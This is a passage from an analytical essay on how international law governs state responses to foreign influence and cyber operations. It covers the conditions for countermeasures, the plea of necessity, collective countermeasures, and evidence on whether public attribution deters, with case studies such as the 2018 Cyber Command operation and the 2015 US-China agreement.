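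The injured state should, as far as possible, choose a measure it can undo, such as freezing an account rather than emptying it. It must end the measure as soon as the other state has stopped the wrongful act and repaired the damage. It must also suspend the measure if the act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state is obstructing the proceedings.

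Not all governments accept these conditions as binding custom. Dias records that while the Commission was drafting them, the United States said that the conditions beyond necessity and proportionality were "far from clear". Some developing countries objected in the 1990s that countermeasures themselves favoured powerful states, and China, Cuba and Brazil have since opposed their use in cyberspace on legal or political grounds.

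### Duties that survive

Whatever the other state has done, Article 50 requires a state taking countermeasures to respect the ban on threatening or using force, the protection of fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms, which no state may depart from. A government could not lawfully answer a disinformation campaign by derailing a train, even through a cyber operation.

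Countermeasures may not affect the inviolability of diplomats and consuls, or of their premises, archives and documents. The International Law Commission reasoned that governments most need open channels of communication during disputes, and that diplomats would otherwise become hostages for their government's conduct. A host government therefore cannot justify hacking an embassy's archives as a countermeasure, though it could withdraw lesser privileges if it met the other conditions for countermeasures.

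Treaties can also rule out countermeasures. A World Trade Organization member needs the organisation's authorisation to suspend trade concessions in response to another member's breach, and EU law does not allow one member state to take countermeasures against another for breaching EU law. If a treaty between the two states requires them to take the dispute to a tribunal, the injured state must also follow that procedure.

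### A worked example

Suppose State B's security service sends false voting dates to State A's citizens from several thousand fake accounts. The messages start on Friday and the vote is on Sunday. A single server in B controls the accounts, and A has good proof of who runs it. Assume the messages are numerous enough to breach A's sovereignty, and probably the rule of non-intervention.

A considers disabling the server, suspending the landing rights that a treaty gives B's national airline, or spreading a false story in B that its banks are about to limit withdrawals.

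| Condition | Disable the server | Suspend landing rights | Spread the bank story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior wrongful act | Met once the messages begin | Met once the messages begin | Met once the messages begin |
| Right target | Met, because the server is in B | Met | Doubtful, because it harms B's public directly |
| Aim of inducing compliance | Met if direct action counts | Met, though unlikely to work by Sunday | Hard to show; looks like revenge |
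| Proportionality | Probably met if the server does little else | Depends on how many flights and for how long | Probably not met, since a bank run could ruin people |
| Notice | Demand first; urgency excuses the rest | Demand, announcement and offer of talks | Demand, announcement and offer of talks, which would expose the lie |
| Reversibility | Met if A blocks the server; doubtful if A wipes it | Met | Not met |
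| Duties that survive | Respected unless essential services depend on the server | Respected | Probably breached, because of the harm to people's rights |
| End when the wrong ends | A can restore the connection | A can restore the flights | A cannot recall a rumour |

Disabling the server is the best option, but the details matter. If the messages reach 400,000 of A's four million voters, the financial damage might be only the cost of a public correction, but the arbitrators in the airline case refused to compare only financial losses. The right to hold an election on the appointed day is important enough to justify a response that costs B much more than one server, but it would not justify cutting off the internet in the city where the server is located.

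The server may also host other customers, as rented machines often do. A should block only the operators' traffic, because harm to the other customers counts towards proportionality and one of them might be a hospital. If the operators had rented the server in State C, A could not use B's wrongdoing to justify an operation there. It would do better to ask C's authorities to act.

A must still make the initial demand, even in an urgent case. Its foreign minister could call B's ambassador on Friday evening and insist that the messages stop, without mentioning the server.

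Suspending landing rights works more slowly, because an airline's losses take time to affect B's government, but it is easier to explain in public and needs no cyber capability. A has to choose carefully which treaty benefit to suspend. Raising tariffs on B's goods would break trade rules if both states are members of the World Trade Organization, unless a security exception applied. A would also have to follow any dispute procedure in the air treaty. If only a few hundred people missed the vote, A could easily defend cancelling two flights a week, but probably not closing its airspace to B for years.

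The bank story most resembles what B did, and it is the worst option. The Articles do not entitle a state to respond in kind. In a draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission rejected strict reciprocity partly because it would reward a state for committing outrages that its victim should not copy. A might argue that it owes no human rights obligations to people in B because they are outside its territory, but governments reject that argument when a foreign security service intimidates dissidents living on their territory.

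A milder lie might not break international law, for the same reasons that most false stories do not. State A would then need no legal justification for it, but the lie would also put little pressure on State B's government.

### When the vote is already over

The assumption that A identifies B before polling day is optimistic. Germany publicly attributed Storm-1516 to Russia almost ten months after its 2025 election. If A is sure only after the vote, disabling the server will not stop any message in time to influence voters.

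Under Article 14, a breach that is not continuing is complete when the act is performed, even if its effects last. The lasting effects of a distorted election therefore don't make the breach a continuing one. The injured state can still take countermeasures to obtain reparation after the breach has ended. The Commission explains in *Countermeasures* that a state could otherwise escape countermeasures by completing its wrongful act.

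Suspending the landing rights is now the better choice. If A had to repeat the vote in one district at a cost of €3 million, it could suspend them until B paid. B would probably deny everything, and the suspension could last a long time, but B could get it lifted by agreeing to take the dispute to a court that can bind both states.

A probably most wants B to promise to leave the next election alone, and B owes assurances of non-repetition if the circumstances require them. But the Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures just to obtain an apology from a state that had stopped its wrongful conduct and paid compensation, and it applied similar reasoning to assurances. A has a stronger case for countermeasures if B has paid no compensation or has interfered before.

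Repeated interference might also give A more time to respond. Under Article 15, a series of acts that is unlawful as a whole counts as one breach lasting from the first act to the last. If false voting dates in three successive elections formed such a series, A could take countermeasures between elections. However, the article covers wrongs that international law defines in the aggregate, such as genocide, and it is unclear whether unlawful intervention is one of them.

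### Operations that may need no excuse

A government does not have to meet the conditions for countermeasures if its operation breaks no rule of international law. The safest such operation is telling the truth. The targeted state can publish evidence of the campaign, translate it and broadcast it under its own name to the public of the state responsible. That state may call this interference, but accurate information leaves people free to decide. A truthful broadcast could still breach the ban on inciting revolt, however, if it urged soldiers to overthrow their government.

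A state can also act on its own networks. Examples of lawful but unfriendly acts in CCDCOE's *Collective responses to cyber operations* include warning another state's cyber operatives, slowing their malicious operations, and observing them through "honeypots", which are decoy systems that attract intruders.

States disagree about whether entering computers abroad breaches sovereignty. France treats any unauthorised penetration of a state's systems as a breach, and Iran has taken a similar view. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the approach of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, under which a breach depends on whether the operation damages equipment, makes it stop working or interferes with government functions. Denmark also regards sovereignty as a rule that a state can breach, but Britain, the main dissenter, does not.

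Suppose state A copies the operators' work schedules from their server and changes nothing. France would consider this a breach of sovereignty, but Britain would not. States that follow the *Tallinn Manual* probably would not either, because the server still works. Blocking the server for a day is a less certain case under the *Tallinn Manual*, since the server stops working but suffers no lasting harm. Wiping its disks would be harder to defend. Britain would ask only whether any of these acts was coercive or a use of force, and disabling one propaganda server would rarely be either.

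NATO members have moved closer to agreement on the clear cases. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a 2026 summary of research at CCDCOE, 27 of the 32 allies have stated their views, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most would treat a cyber operation that causes substantial harm on another state's territory as a breach and one with negligible effects as lawful, and would judge anything in between case by case. Blocking a troll farm's server for a day falls into this middle category.

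A government that adopts the permissive view has to accept that if it may quietly enter another state's servers without breaking the law, other states may do the same to its servers.

### Cyber Command and the Internet Research Agency

The best-known cyber operation against an influence operation took place on 6 November 2018, the day of the US midterm elections. *The Washington Post* reported the following February that US Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. The outage reportedly lasted a day or so and was meant to stop the agency from casting doubt on the results while officials counted votes. In the weeks before, Cyber Command had sent messages directly to Russian operators to tell them that Americans had identified them.

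A Russian news outlet linked to the agency gave a different account, claiming that the attackers had damaged storage on an office server and wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. President Trump confirmed in a 2020 interview that he had ordered an attack on the agency, but the US government has not published a legal justification for it.

American law posed little obstacle, because a defence act passed in August 2018 authorised the military to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace against active campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, including attempts to influence American elections.

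The simplest argument under international law is that the 2018 operation was lawful without any special justification. In a March 2020 speech, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was not enough consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent, if they fall short of force and prohibited intervention. Cutting off one company's internet access for a day fits that description. Ney was not explaining this operation, but government lawyers probably held a similar view in 2018. France's published position would support the opposite conclusion.

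A countermeasure would have been harder to justify. The United States would have needed to show that the agency's work was Russia's own conduct, and the 2018 indictment did not allege that the Russian government had directed it. In 2019 Judge Friedrich criticised the Justice Department for public statements that implied such a link. The United States would also have had to identify the rule the agency had broken, when most of its posts were ordinary political agitation under false names. It could have argued instead that Russia had failed to stop harmful activity on its territory, but it has doubted that states have a binding duty to do so in cyberspace.

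The other conditions would have been easier to meet. American prosecutors had accused the agency's backers only weeks earlier of continuing to interfere in the midterms, so the interference was probably still under way. The interruption was short and, as the *Post* described it, easy to reverse. It is less clear whether the United States demanded that Russia stop, as Article 52 requires, since messages to individual operators are not a demand to their government. And if American forces did wipe servers in Sweden and Estonia, Russia's wrongdoing could not have excused a breach of those countries' sovereignty.

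Because a US government force carried out the operation, it did not raise the question of what private companies may do. Companies have no right to take countermeasures themselves, though they may carry them out on behalf of a state, which is then responsible for their actions. The Trump administration's recent plan for cyber operations has revived the argument over private "hack-backs", in which a victim breaks into the attacker's systems. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) calls them unacceptable from France's point of view. A platform that attacked a troll farm's server on its own initiative could not justify the attack as a countermeasure and would probably be committing a crime in at least one country.

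### Whether allies may act

Russian operations have frequently targeted Moldova, which has far less ability than the United States to disable a Russian server. It is disputed whether a stronger ally may lawfully do so on Moldova's behalf.

An ally can at least help Moldova take its own countermeasure. Canada's position, quoted by CCDCOE, allows assistance at the injured state's request, for instance where that state lacks technical expertise, but leaves decisions about the response solely to the injured state. Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if one state places a unit at another's disposal, the unit's conduct can count as the act of the borrowing state. A Romanian cyber team might therefore be able to carry out a Moldovan countermeasure, provided it actually took its orders from Chișinău.

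The disagreement begins when an ally acts in its own name. According to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, governments and scholars often confuse two kinds of countermeasure. A third-party countermeasure responds to a breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide, or to a group of states that includes the responding state. A collective countermeasure, in the narrower sense, supports an injured state regardless of which obligation the wrongdoer broke.

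The International Law Commission provisionally accepted third-party countermeasures in 2000 but dropped them after several influential states objected. Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility now refers only to "lawful measures" by states with a legal interest in the obligation, which leaves open whether countermeasures are among them. The Commission had reviewed cases of uninjured states acting, including European trade measures against Argentina over the Falklands in 1982 and flight bans against Yugoslavia in 1998. Britain at first intended to give Yugoslavia the year's notice required by their aviation agreement, then stopped the flights immediately, arguing that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice. The Commission found the practice sparse and confined to a limited number of states.

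In 2019 governments returned to the question of whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, this time to support the victim of a cyber operation. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued in May that they may, while the French defence ministry said in September that collective countermeasures were not authorised (both quoted in Schack). *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) places New Zealand between these two positions. Other governments have since taken a range of positions.

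| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim | Estonia; Costa Rica, if the victim asks |
| Open to this in limited circumstances, at the victim's request | New Zealand |
| Possible where the wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to all states | Austria and Denmark; Ireland and Poland, chiefly for the gravest breaches |
| Open to discussing how the law could accommodate requests for help | Britain |
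| Not authorised, or not supported by enough practice so far | France, Canada |

Countries that accept countermeasures on another state's behalf only for breaches of obligations owed to all states could seldom use them against an influence operation. A state owes the duty not to intervene in Moldova's election mainly to Moldova. An ally could argue that interference in an election violates the people's right to self-determination, a right the International Court of Justice has recognised as the concern of all states. That argument is plausible for a campaign that puts a foreign power's candidate in office, but weak for a network of fake news sites.

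Dias concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence for a right to act in the general interest, though support was growing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She found no right for states without a legal interest in the obligation. The dispute was still unsettled in 2025, when *Police Your Own*, by Strasberg and Gherezghiher of the US Marine Corps' cyber command, proposed developing the law by adapting the "unwilling or unable" test. Some governments use this test for self-defence, to allow force on the territory of a state that cannot or will not stop attacks from there.

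The legal situation in 2026 is much the same. Belgium and Slovenia have recently published positions on cyber law, and Estonia, the leading supporter of collective countermeasures, has signalled that it will revise its own. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with published positions, too few to show what states generally accept as law. Gooden's count of 42 would make little difference.

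Supporters of collective countermeasures have a good practical argument, since a right that only well-equipped states can exercise is of little use to Moldova. But collective countermeasures would also let more governments decide for themselves that another state had broken the law, and the strongest would do most of the enforcing. Allies that took countermeasures based on the same mistaken intelligence would all be acting unlawfully. They can still do a good deal without that risk, because joint accusations and most joint sanctions are lawful whether or not collective countermeasures are.

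### Necessity

The plea of necessity excuses a state that breaks a rule of international law to protect itself from a grave danger. It seems well suited to influence operations because the state need not prove who is responsible or that anyone has broken the law. The state can act before the harm occurs, and it may even break into a server in an innocent third country.

Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if one of its essential interests faces a grave and imminent peril and it has no other way to protect that interest. Its act must also not do serious harm to the essential interests of other affected states or of the international community. A state cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the danger, or if the rule it broke excludes necessity.

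A working election is surely an essential interest, but the peril required for a plea of necessity is harder to show. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a peril as grave enough only if it threatens to destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional, and few disinformation campaigns come close. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary claimed that the dam project threatened the environment. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest but found the danger too uncertain and not imminent, and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. It also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

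A plea of necessity usually fails because the state must have no other way to protect itself. If someone is sending false voting dates, the election commission can correct them on television and by text message, ask platforms to remove the accounts, or keep polling stations open longer. A court may be able to order a new vote, as Romania's did in 2024. These remedies are expensive and embarrassing, but they still count as other ways, even if breaking into a server would be cheaper.

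A plea of necessity could fit a case like the following. Suppose that late on the night before the vote, cloned voices of local officials tell half the electorate that voting has moved, while the same attackers jam the election commission's website and phone lines. The attackers' server is in a neighbouring country whose authorities do not answer. Blocking it for twelve hours might be the only reasonable way to protect the vote, and would do the neighbour little harm. But this argument depends largely on the jamming, because without it the commission could correct the message. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still have to compensate the neighbour for any material loss.

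## Whether public naming deters: the evidence from cyber norms

Countermeasures are legally risky and the plea of necessity rarely succeeds, so a government that uncovers a foreign operation often does no more than name the state it holds responsible. Officials often defend naming as a deterrent, arguing that a state that expects exposure will hold back. The longest record for testing that theory comes from hacking, which governments have regularly and publicly blamed on other states since about 2013.

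### A simple model of deterrence

A state will refrain from an operation if it expects to lose more than it gains. Its expected loss has two parts: the cost of running the operation, and the cost that blame would bring multiplied by the chance of being blamed. As a formula, the state refrains if

B < C + p × K

where B is the expected benefit, C the operating cost, p the chance of blame and K the cost that blame brings.

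The figures in this table are invented, and only their relative size matters. The benefit is 10 in every row.

| Situation | Operating cost (C) | Chance of blame (p) | Cost of blame (K) | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody names the state | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Goes ahead |
| Naming, no penalty | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Goes ahead |
| Naming, small penalty | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Goes ahead |
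| Naming, large penalty | 4 | 0.5 | 14 | 11 | Refrains |
| Same large penalty, cheap AI content | 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 8 | Goes ahead |

Public naming does not deter a state if no penalty follows, even if the target identifies the culprit every time. James Lewis, a veteran American cyber policy expert, made this point about accused governments in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work. Will Anything?* (2024): "they know you're not going to do anything".

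The cheaper content is to produce, the larger the penalty needed to deter an operation. If an operation costs 4, the penalty must exceed 12. If AI cuts that cost to 1, the penalty must exceed 18. If language models also make operators harder to identify, and the chance of blame falls to 0.3, the penalty must exceed 30. But if logs kept by AI companies raised the chance of blame to 0.75, a penalty above 12 would again be enough.

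Making blame more damaging to the state behind an operation is deterrence by punishment. A government can also try deterrence by denial, which means making the operation unlikely to succeed. If platforms removed accounts so fast that the expected benefit fell from 10 to 3, a state facing an operating cost of 4 would not run the operation, whether or not anyone blamed it. At an operating cost of 1 it would still go ahead, so cheap AI content weakens denial as well. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) applies this reasoning more formally to an invented cyberattack on power grids and ports. The attacker weighs its gains and losses and studies how well the defender can detect and attribute the attack, while the defender tries to improve both abilities.

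Naming can matter even when no penalty follows. An accusation can itself hurt a government that cares about its reputation, and Beijing probably cares more than Pyongyang. Publishing an operator's methods may force it to rebuild its tools, which raises its operating costs, and a warned audience may stop believing the material, which reduces the operation's benefit. But publicity can also increase that benefit, for instance if the operation aims to make voters doubt their elections and the accusation persuades them that foreign interference is widespread.

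Penalties also deter only if they depend on what the state does next. Russia is already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine. If the Kremlin expects those sanctions to stay whatever its propagandists do, they give it no reason to forgo the next operation, however severe they are.

The model also treats an operation as a single yes-or-no decision, but hackers and propagandists work year-round. Naming them might make them work less, or move to another country, without stopping them. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* reports that many specialists who once applied traditional deterrence theory to cyber operations now think it fits them badly.

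### The UN norms as a test

Cyber operations are a good place to look for a deterrent effect from public naming because governments have at least agreed on some rules. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, proposed eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Three matter most in disputes between states. A state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, should not harm its computer emergency teams, and should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. The rest mostly encourage good conduct, such as helping a state whose hospitals or power supply are under attack, reporting software flaws responsibly and respecting human rights online. Under another norm, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of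 attribution.

In 2021 all UN members endorsed the norms in a working group. According to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, this made them politically binding, though experience since 2015 had shown that agreement alone was not enough. The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, decides by consensus and cannot rule on whether a state broke a norm, so enforcement still depends on what individual governments say and do.

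None of the eleven norms mentions influence operations, so a government that accuses Russia of running fake news sites cannot cite a rule that Russia endorsed, as it could if it accused Russia of attacking a power grid. If naming has failed to restrain hacking, reputation alone is unlikely to restrain propaganda. However, exposure may hurt propaganda more than hacking, because a covert campaign may lose much of its value once readers know who is behind it, while hackers keep what they have stolen.

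### Case studies of accusations and charges

*A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013, to see whether states had accepted the manual's rules. It found it unclear whether states were ready to do so. Governments showed uneven interest in legal certainty and often treated international law as an optional part of their response. Efrony and Shany thought, however, that the growing need to respond to attacks together might make states more favourable to the rules.

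The study bears on deterrence indirectly, through the consequences of being blamed, and does not measure whether attacks became rarer after an accusation. If the accuser doesn't say which rule the other state broke, other governments have less reason to join the accusation, and the accused government can dismiss it as an ordinary political quarrel.

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) examines criminal charges, the most detailed form of public naming. It covers 24 American cases since 2014 in which prosecutors had alleged, or appeared to be dealing with, state-backed hacking or influence work. Seven concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Prosecutors had charged 93 foreign nationals, but police had arrested only 6% of them. Hinck and Maurer conclude that the consequences of charges did not seem serious enough to make the states involved stop.

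The harm to individuals and contractors was clearer. In November 2017 prosecutors accused three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, of stealing secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the technology firm Trimble. The company disbanded a month later. Canada extradited Karim Baratov, a criminal hacker living there whom Russian FSB officers had used in their attack on Yahoo, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. In the model's terms, such cases raise the operating cost, since a state may have to pay more for its next contractor or find one who never travels. As Hinck and Maurer acknowledge, it is still unclear whether these cases have made recruiting harder.

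Exposure can also damage an agency in ways the accuser did not plan. In October 2018 the Dutch government published an unusually detailed account of how GRU officers had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Britain and the United States released names too. The investigative group Bellingcat used the names to search a vehicle registration list and found 305 people who appeared to be GRU operatives.

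But the events behind that accusation also suggest that shaming can backfire. The GRU had targeted the OPCW while it was investigating the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, and the anti-doping bodies that had exposed Russian athletes. Hinck and Maurer read this as a reaction to shame, in which Russia cared about the accusations but responded with more hacking to discredit the investigators. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom they cite, worried that blaming Russia for its 2016 influence campaign might have made the campaign look more effective than it was.

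The accuser's own interests help keep penalties small. When prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018, the Justice Department reportedly also wanted sanctions on several companies. The Treasury resisted, arguing that sanctions would escalate the trade war. Sanctions on a large economy also hurt the country that imposes them, and the target can see this.

These are case studies, and none compares a charged group with a similar uncharged one. They also cannot separate the effect of an indictment from the effects of sanctions, arrests and trade disputes at the time. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) criticized academic research for giving governments little help in deciding when to name a state. They offer a framework for that decision but do not present it as a test of whether naming works. They argue that more public attribution is not always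 better, and that it can succeed only as part of a strategy with a consistent goal. That seems right, and it makes deterrence difficult to assess, because a government may name a state mainly to reassure voters or warn network defenders.

### A measurement from network traffic

The best recent quantitative study is about publishing hackers' tools and addresses, not naming states, but it tests part of the same theory. American officials have argued since 2018 that publishing these details burdens hackers, because they must abandon an address or a piece of malware once defenders know about it.

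Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* using "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as internet addresses and domain names that help defenders recognise an intruder. They took the indicators that two leading security companies had sent to their customers, and a partner organisation searched for them in almost a year of traffic records from several government networks. The records also covered the period before publication, so the team could see whether hackers had already been using an address. Earlier studies had mostly looked only at what happened after publication.

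Of the roughly 248,000 indicators that turned up in the traffic within 50 days of publication, 81% were last seen before the company published anything. Activity peaked about 30 days before publication, so the companies were mostly describing equipment that hackers had already stopped using.

The team also used a statistical model to compare each indicator with itself over time. The chance of seeing an indicator on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. This supports the theory only weakly, since publication explained about 8% of the variation. Sightings were already falling before publication, so part of the apparent effect may be hackers moving on as they normally would. In a small group of 92 newly registered domains, by contrast, the median last sighting came 28 days after publication, so some operators evidently did not abandon their domains quickly.

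Exposure may still hinder hackers. Bouwman and colleagues point out that hackers may replace their infrastructure early because they expect someone to expose it. Security companies would then be making operations harder for all hackers, even though no single publication has much effect. But hackers may change addresses regardless of exposure, which would also fit the data. The team also could not check which sightings were false alarms, government networks may attract different hackers from banks, and publication to paying customers is much less visible than a foreign minister's statement. The researchers had hoped to study indicators released by governments, but there were too few.

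### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The strongest evidence that one government can change another's behaviour comes from a dispute over stolen trade secrets. For years Chinese hackers had broken into American companies and taken designs, price lists and negotiating plans. The United States accepted that governments spy on each other, but it objected to a government stealing secrets and handing them to its own companies.

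Pressure on China built up in stages. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military that May, just before leaks by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, shifted attention to American spying. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the unit with hacking, the first such charges against officials of a foreign state. A month later Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped hackers steal data on American military aircraft. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late summer newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

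Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The G20 endorsed the same rule that November.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful network intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye's researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, put the fall at 90% in two years and quoted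 officials and executives who thought China was keeping its word.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. If so, the Chinese government could reduce the hacking when it wanted to, and cared enough about the visit to do it.

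There are several competing explanations for the longer decline:

- **American pressure.** The timing fits the charges and Su Bin's arrest in May and June 2014 fairly well. It fits simple exposure less well, since activity was still high more than a year after Mandiant and the Pentagon had publicly blamed the Chinese military.
- **Xi's reforms.** Xi was centralising control of military hacking and running an anti-corruption campaign against officers who used state resources for their own business. Both could have reduced theft even if Washington had done nothing.
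- **Fewer but better operations.** FireEye described the remaining threat as less voluminous but more focused. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One that seemed to have stopped attacking American organisations went on to hack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.
- **What FireEye could see.** Its data came mainly from its own customers and investigations. Companies often discover intrusions months after they begin, so the last few months before a June 2016 report may look quieter than they were.

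FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of the reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and the data probably do not support a more specific explanation. John Carlin, who had run the Justice Department's campaign, claimed in a book that Su Bin's arrest had a particularly large effect on Chinese thinking. This is plausible, because an arrest abroad is a much more serious consequence than an indictment, but Carlin had an obvious interest in the policy's success. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that intelligence officials had also quietly confirmed the decline, but this does not establish its cause.

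The improvement did not last. In late 2017 and early 2018 researchers in the United States began reporting more Chinese theft of trade secrets. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The United States did not formally accuse China of breaking the agreement until December 2018, when prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the ministry over a twelve-year campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Twelve allied countries issued statements criticising China. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) concluded that the American approach had not worked. Williams still held that view in 2020, writing in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers* that Chinese state cybertheft had not meaningfully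 diminished.

Reports of renewed Chinese theft began before the first American tariffs of the trade war, so the trade war cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have removed China's reasons for restraint, since the country soon faced tariffs whatever its hackers did. A simpler explanation is that the threat of sanctions faded after 2015 while the secrets remained as valuable as before.

The episode fits the model quite well. In 2015 the United States had good evidence about who was responsible and a credible threat against companies that needed American customers, and China had a way to avoid the penalty. Naming contributed mainly by making the threat believable. Comparable cases in which naming alone did as much are hard to find.

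It would also be hard to repeat the 2015 deal for influence operations. The United States could offer to give up commercial hacking because it said it did none, but it could not so easily promise to stay out of other countries' public debates. Russia and China would probably want any such promise to cover foreign broadcasters and funding for activists. The 2015 deal also covered a fairly clear category of stolen goods that companies could complain about, though FireEye found that even some of these, such as navigation technology, could serve a company, an army or both.

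### The case for naming without penalties

Finnemore, a political scientist, and Hollis, an international lawyer, think accusations have purposes besides deterrence. Their paper *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) defines a norm as a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. These expectations develop gradually, as governments say what they will not tolerate and others agree, object or stay silent.

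In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Finnemore and Hollis accept that naming has not obviously produced much shame. Accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, and don't change what they do. The accusers seldom mention international law, which makes the law look weak or irrelevant. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that shame should not be the test of whether an accusation works. An accusation also shows third countries where the accuser draws the line. If enough governments make similar accusations and describe the conduct as unlawful, their statements can become evidence of customary law.

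Accusations can also bring allies together. When the United States accused Russia over the OPCW hack, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada joined in, and two months later twelve countries joined in accusing China. Hinck and Maurer think that by late 2018 the charges were becoming more about building these coalitions than about punishing the accused. Such coalitions can be valuable even if Moscow ignores them, because governments that have agreed on who was responsible can move to joint sanctions more quickly.

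Public evidence can settle doubts at home as well. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, many security experts didn't believe it. The criminal complaint of September 2018 added much technical detail and confirmed the FBI's finding, though almost four years late. Charges can also provide a basis for later penalties. In November 2018 the Treasury relied on an indictment of two Iranian ransomware operators to sanction two other Iranians, and published their Bitcoin wallet addresses so that others would refuse to deal with them.

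Eichensehr (2020), a law professor, argues that any international attribution body should add to the present system, not replace it. In her view, accusations from many sources, private as well as official, are more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and reduce conflict. Attribution of influence operations already works this way, with AI companies, platforms, researchers and governments all publishing findings.

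*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) makes the most recent version of the norm-building argument, that repeated accusations can add up to a common practice of holding attackers accountable. It uses data from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents on official attributions between 2000 and 2023, and its case study is Iran's attack on Albanian government systems in July 2022. Albania broke off diplomatic relations in September, about the strongest lawful response short of sanctions, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry.

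Albania's experience is also a reason not to expect quick results. Days after Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran, hackers attacked the computer system it uses at its borders, and the government blamed Iran again. Albania and its allies may still have strengthened the norm, but the data are counts of accusations, and an increase in accusations doesn't show whether states are behaving better.

The main weakness of the argument for free naming is that its supporters can always say it is too early to judge. Norms often take decades to form, so a few years without improvement prove little either way. Better evidence that a norm is forming would be accusers citing it specifically, more countries outside the Western alliance joining in, or accused states trying to justify what they did instead of denying it. Accusers can cite a norm whenever they make an accusation, but Finnemore and Hollis found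 that they rarely did.

### Selective accusers

Most accusations come from a few governments. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, an analysis by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, compared 164 attributions by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The difference is partly due to capability and partly to choice. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, warns that selective naming gives the public a skewed picture of cyber conflict, since people see only the operations that some government found useful to expose. Databases that researchers build from official accusations have the same bias.

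The United States sometimes has a principled reason not to bring charges. It did not charge anyone over the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, which officials regarded as ordinary espionage of the kind American agencies also conduct. But once charges become routine, an unpunished attack may look tolerated. Hinck and Maurer were puzzled that nobody had been charged over NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017 and that caused billions of dollars of damage. Prosecutors later charged six GRU officers over it in October 2020, more than three years after the attack.

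The accusers also run covert operations, such as the US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Reuters, which exposed the campaign in June 2024, reported that it ran from spring 2020 until mid-2021 and found at least 300 Twitter accounts that matched descriptions from former officials. The campaign later expanded to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it spread the claim among Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine. The military was responding to Chinese claims that the United States had brought the virus to Wuhan, but its campaign risked leaving people unvaccinated who had no part in that dispute.

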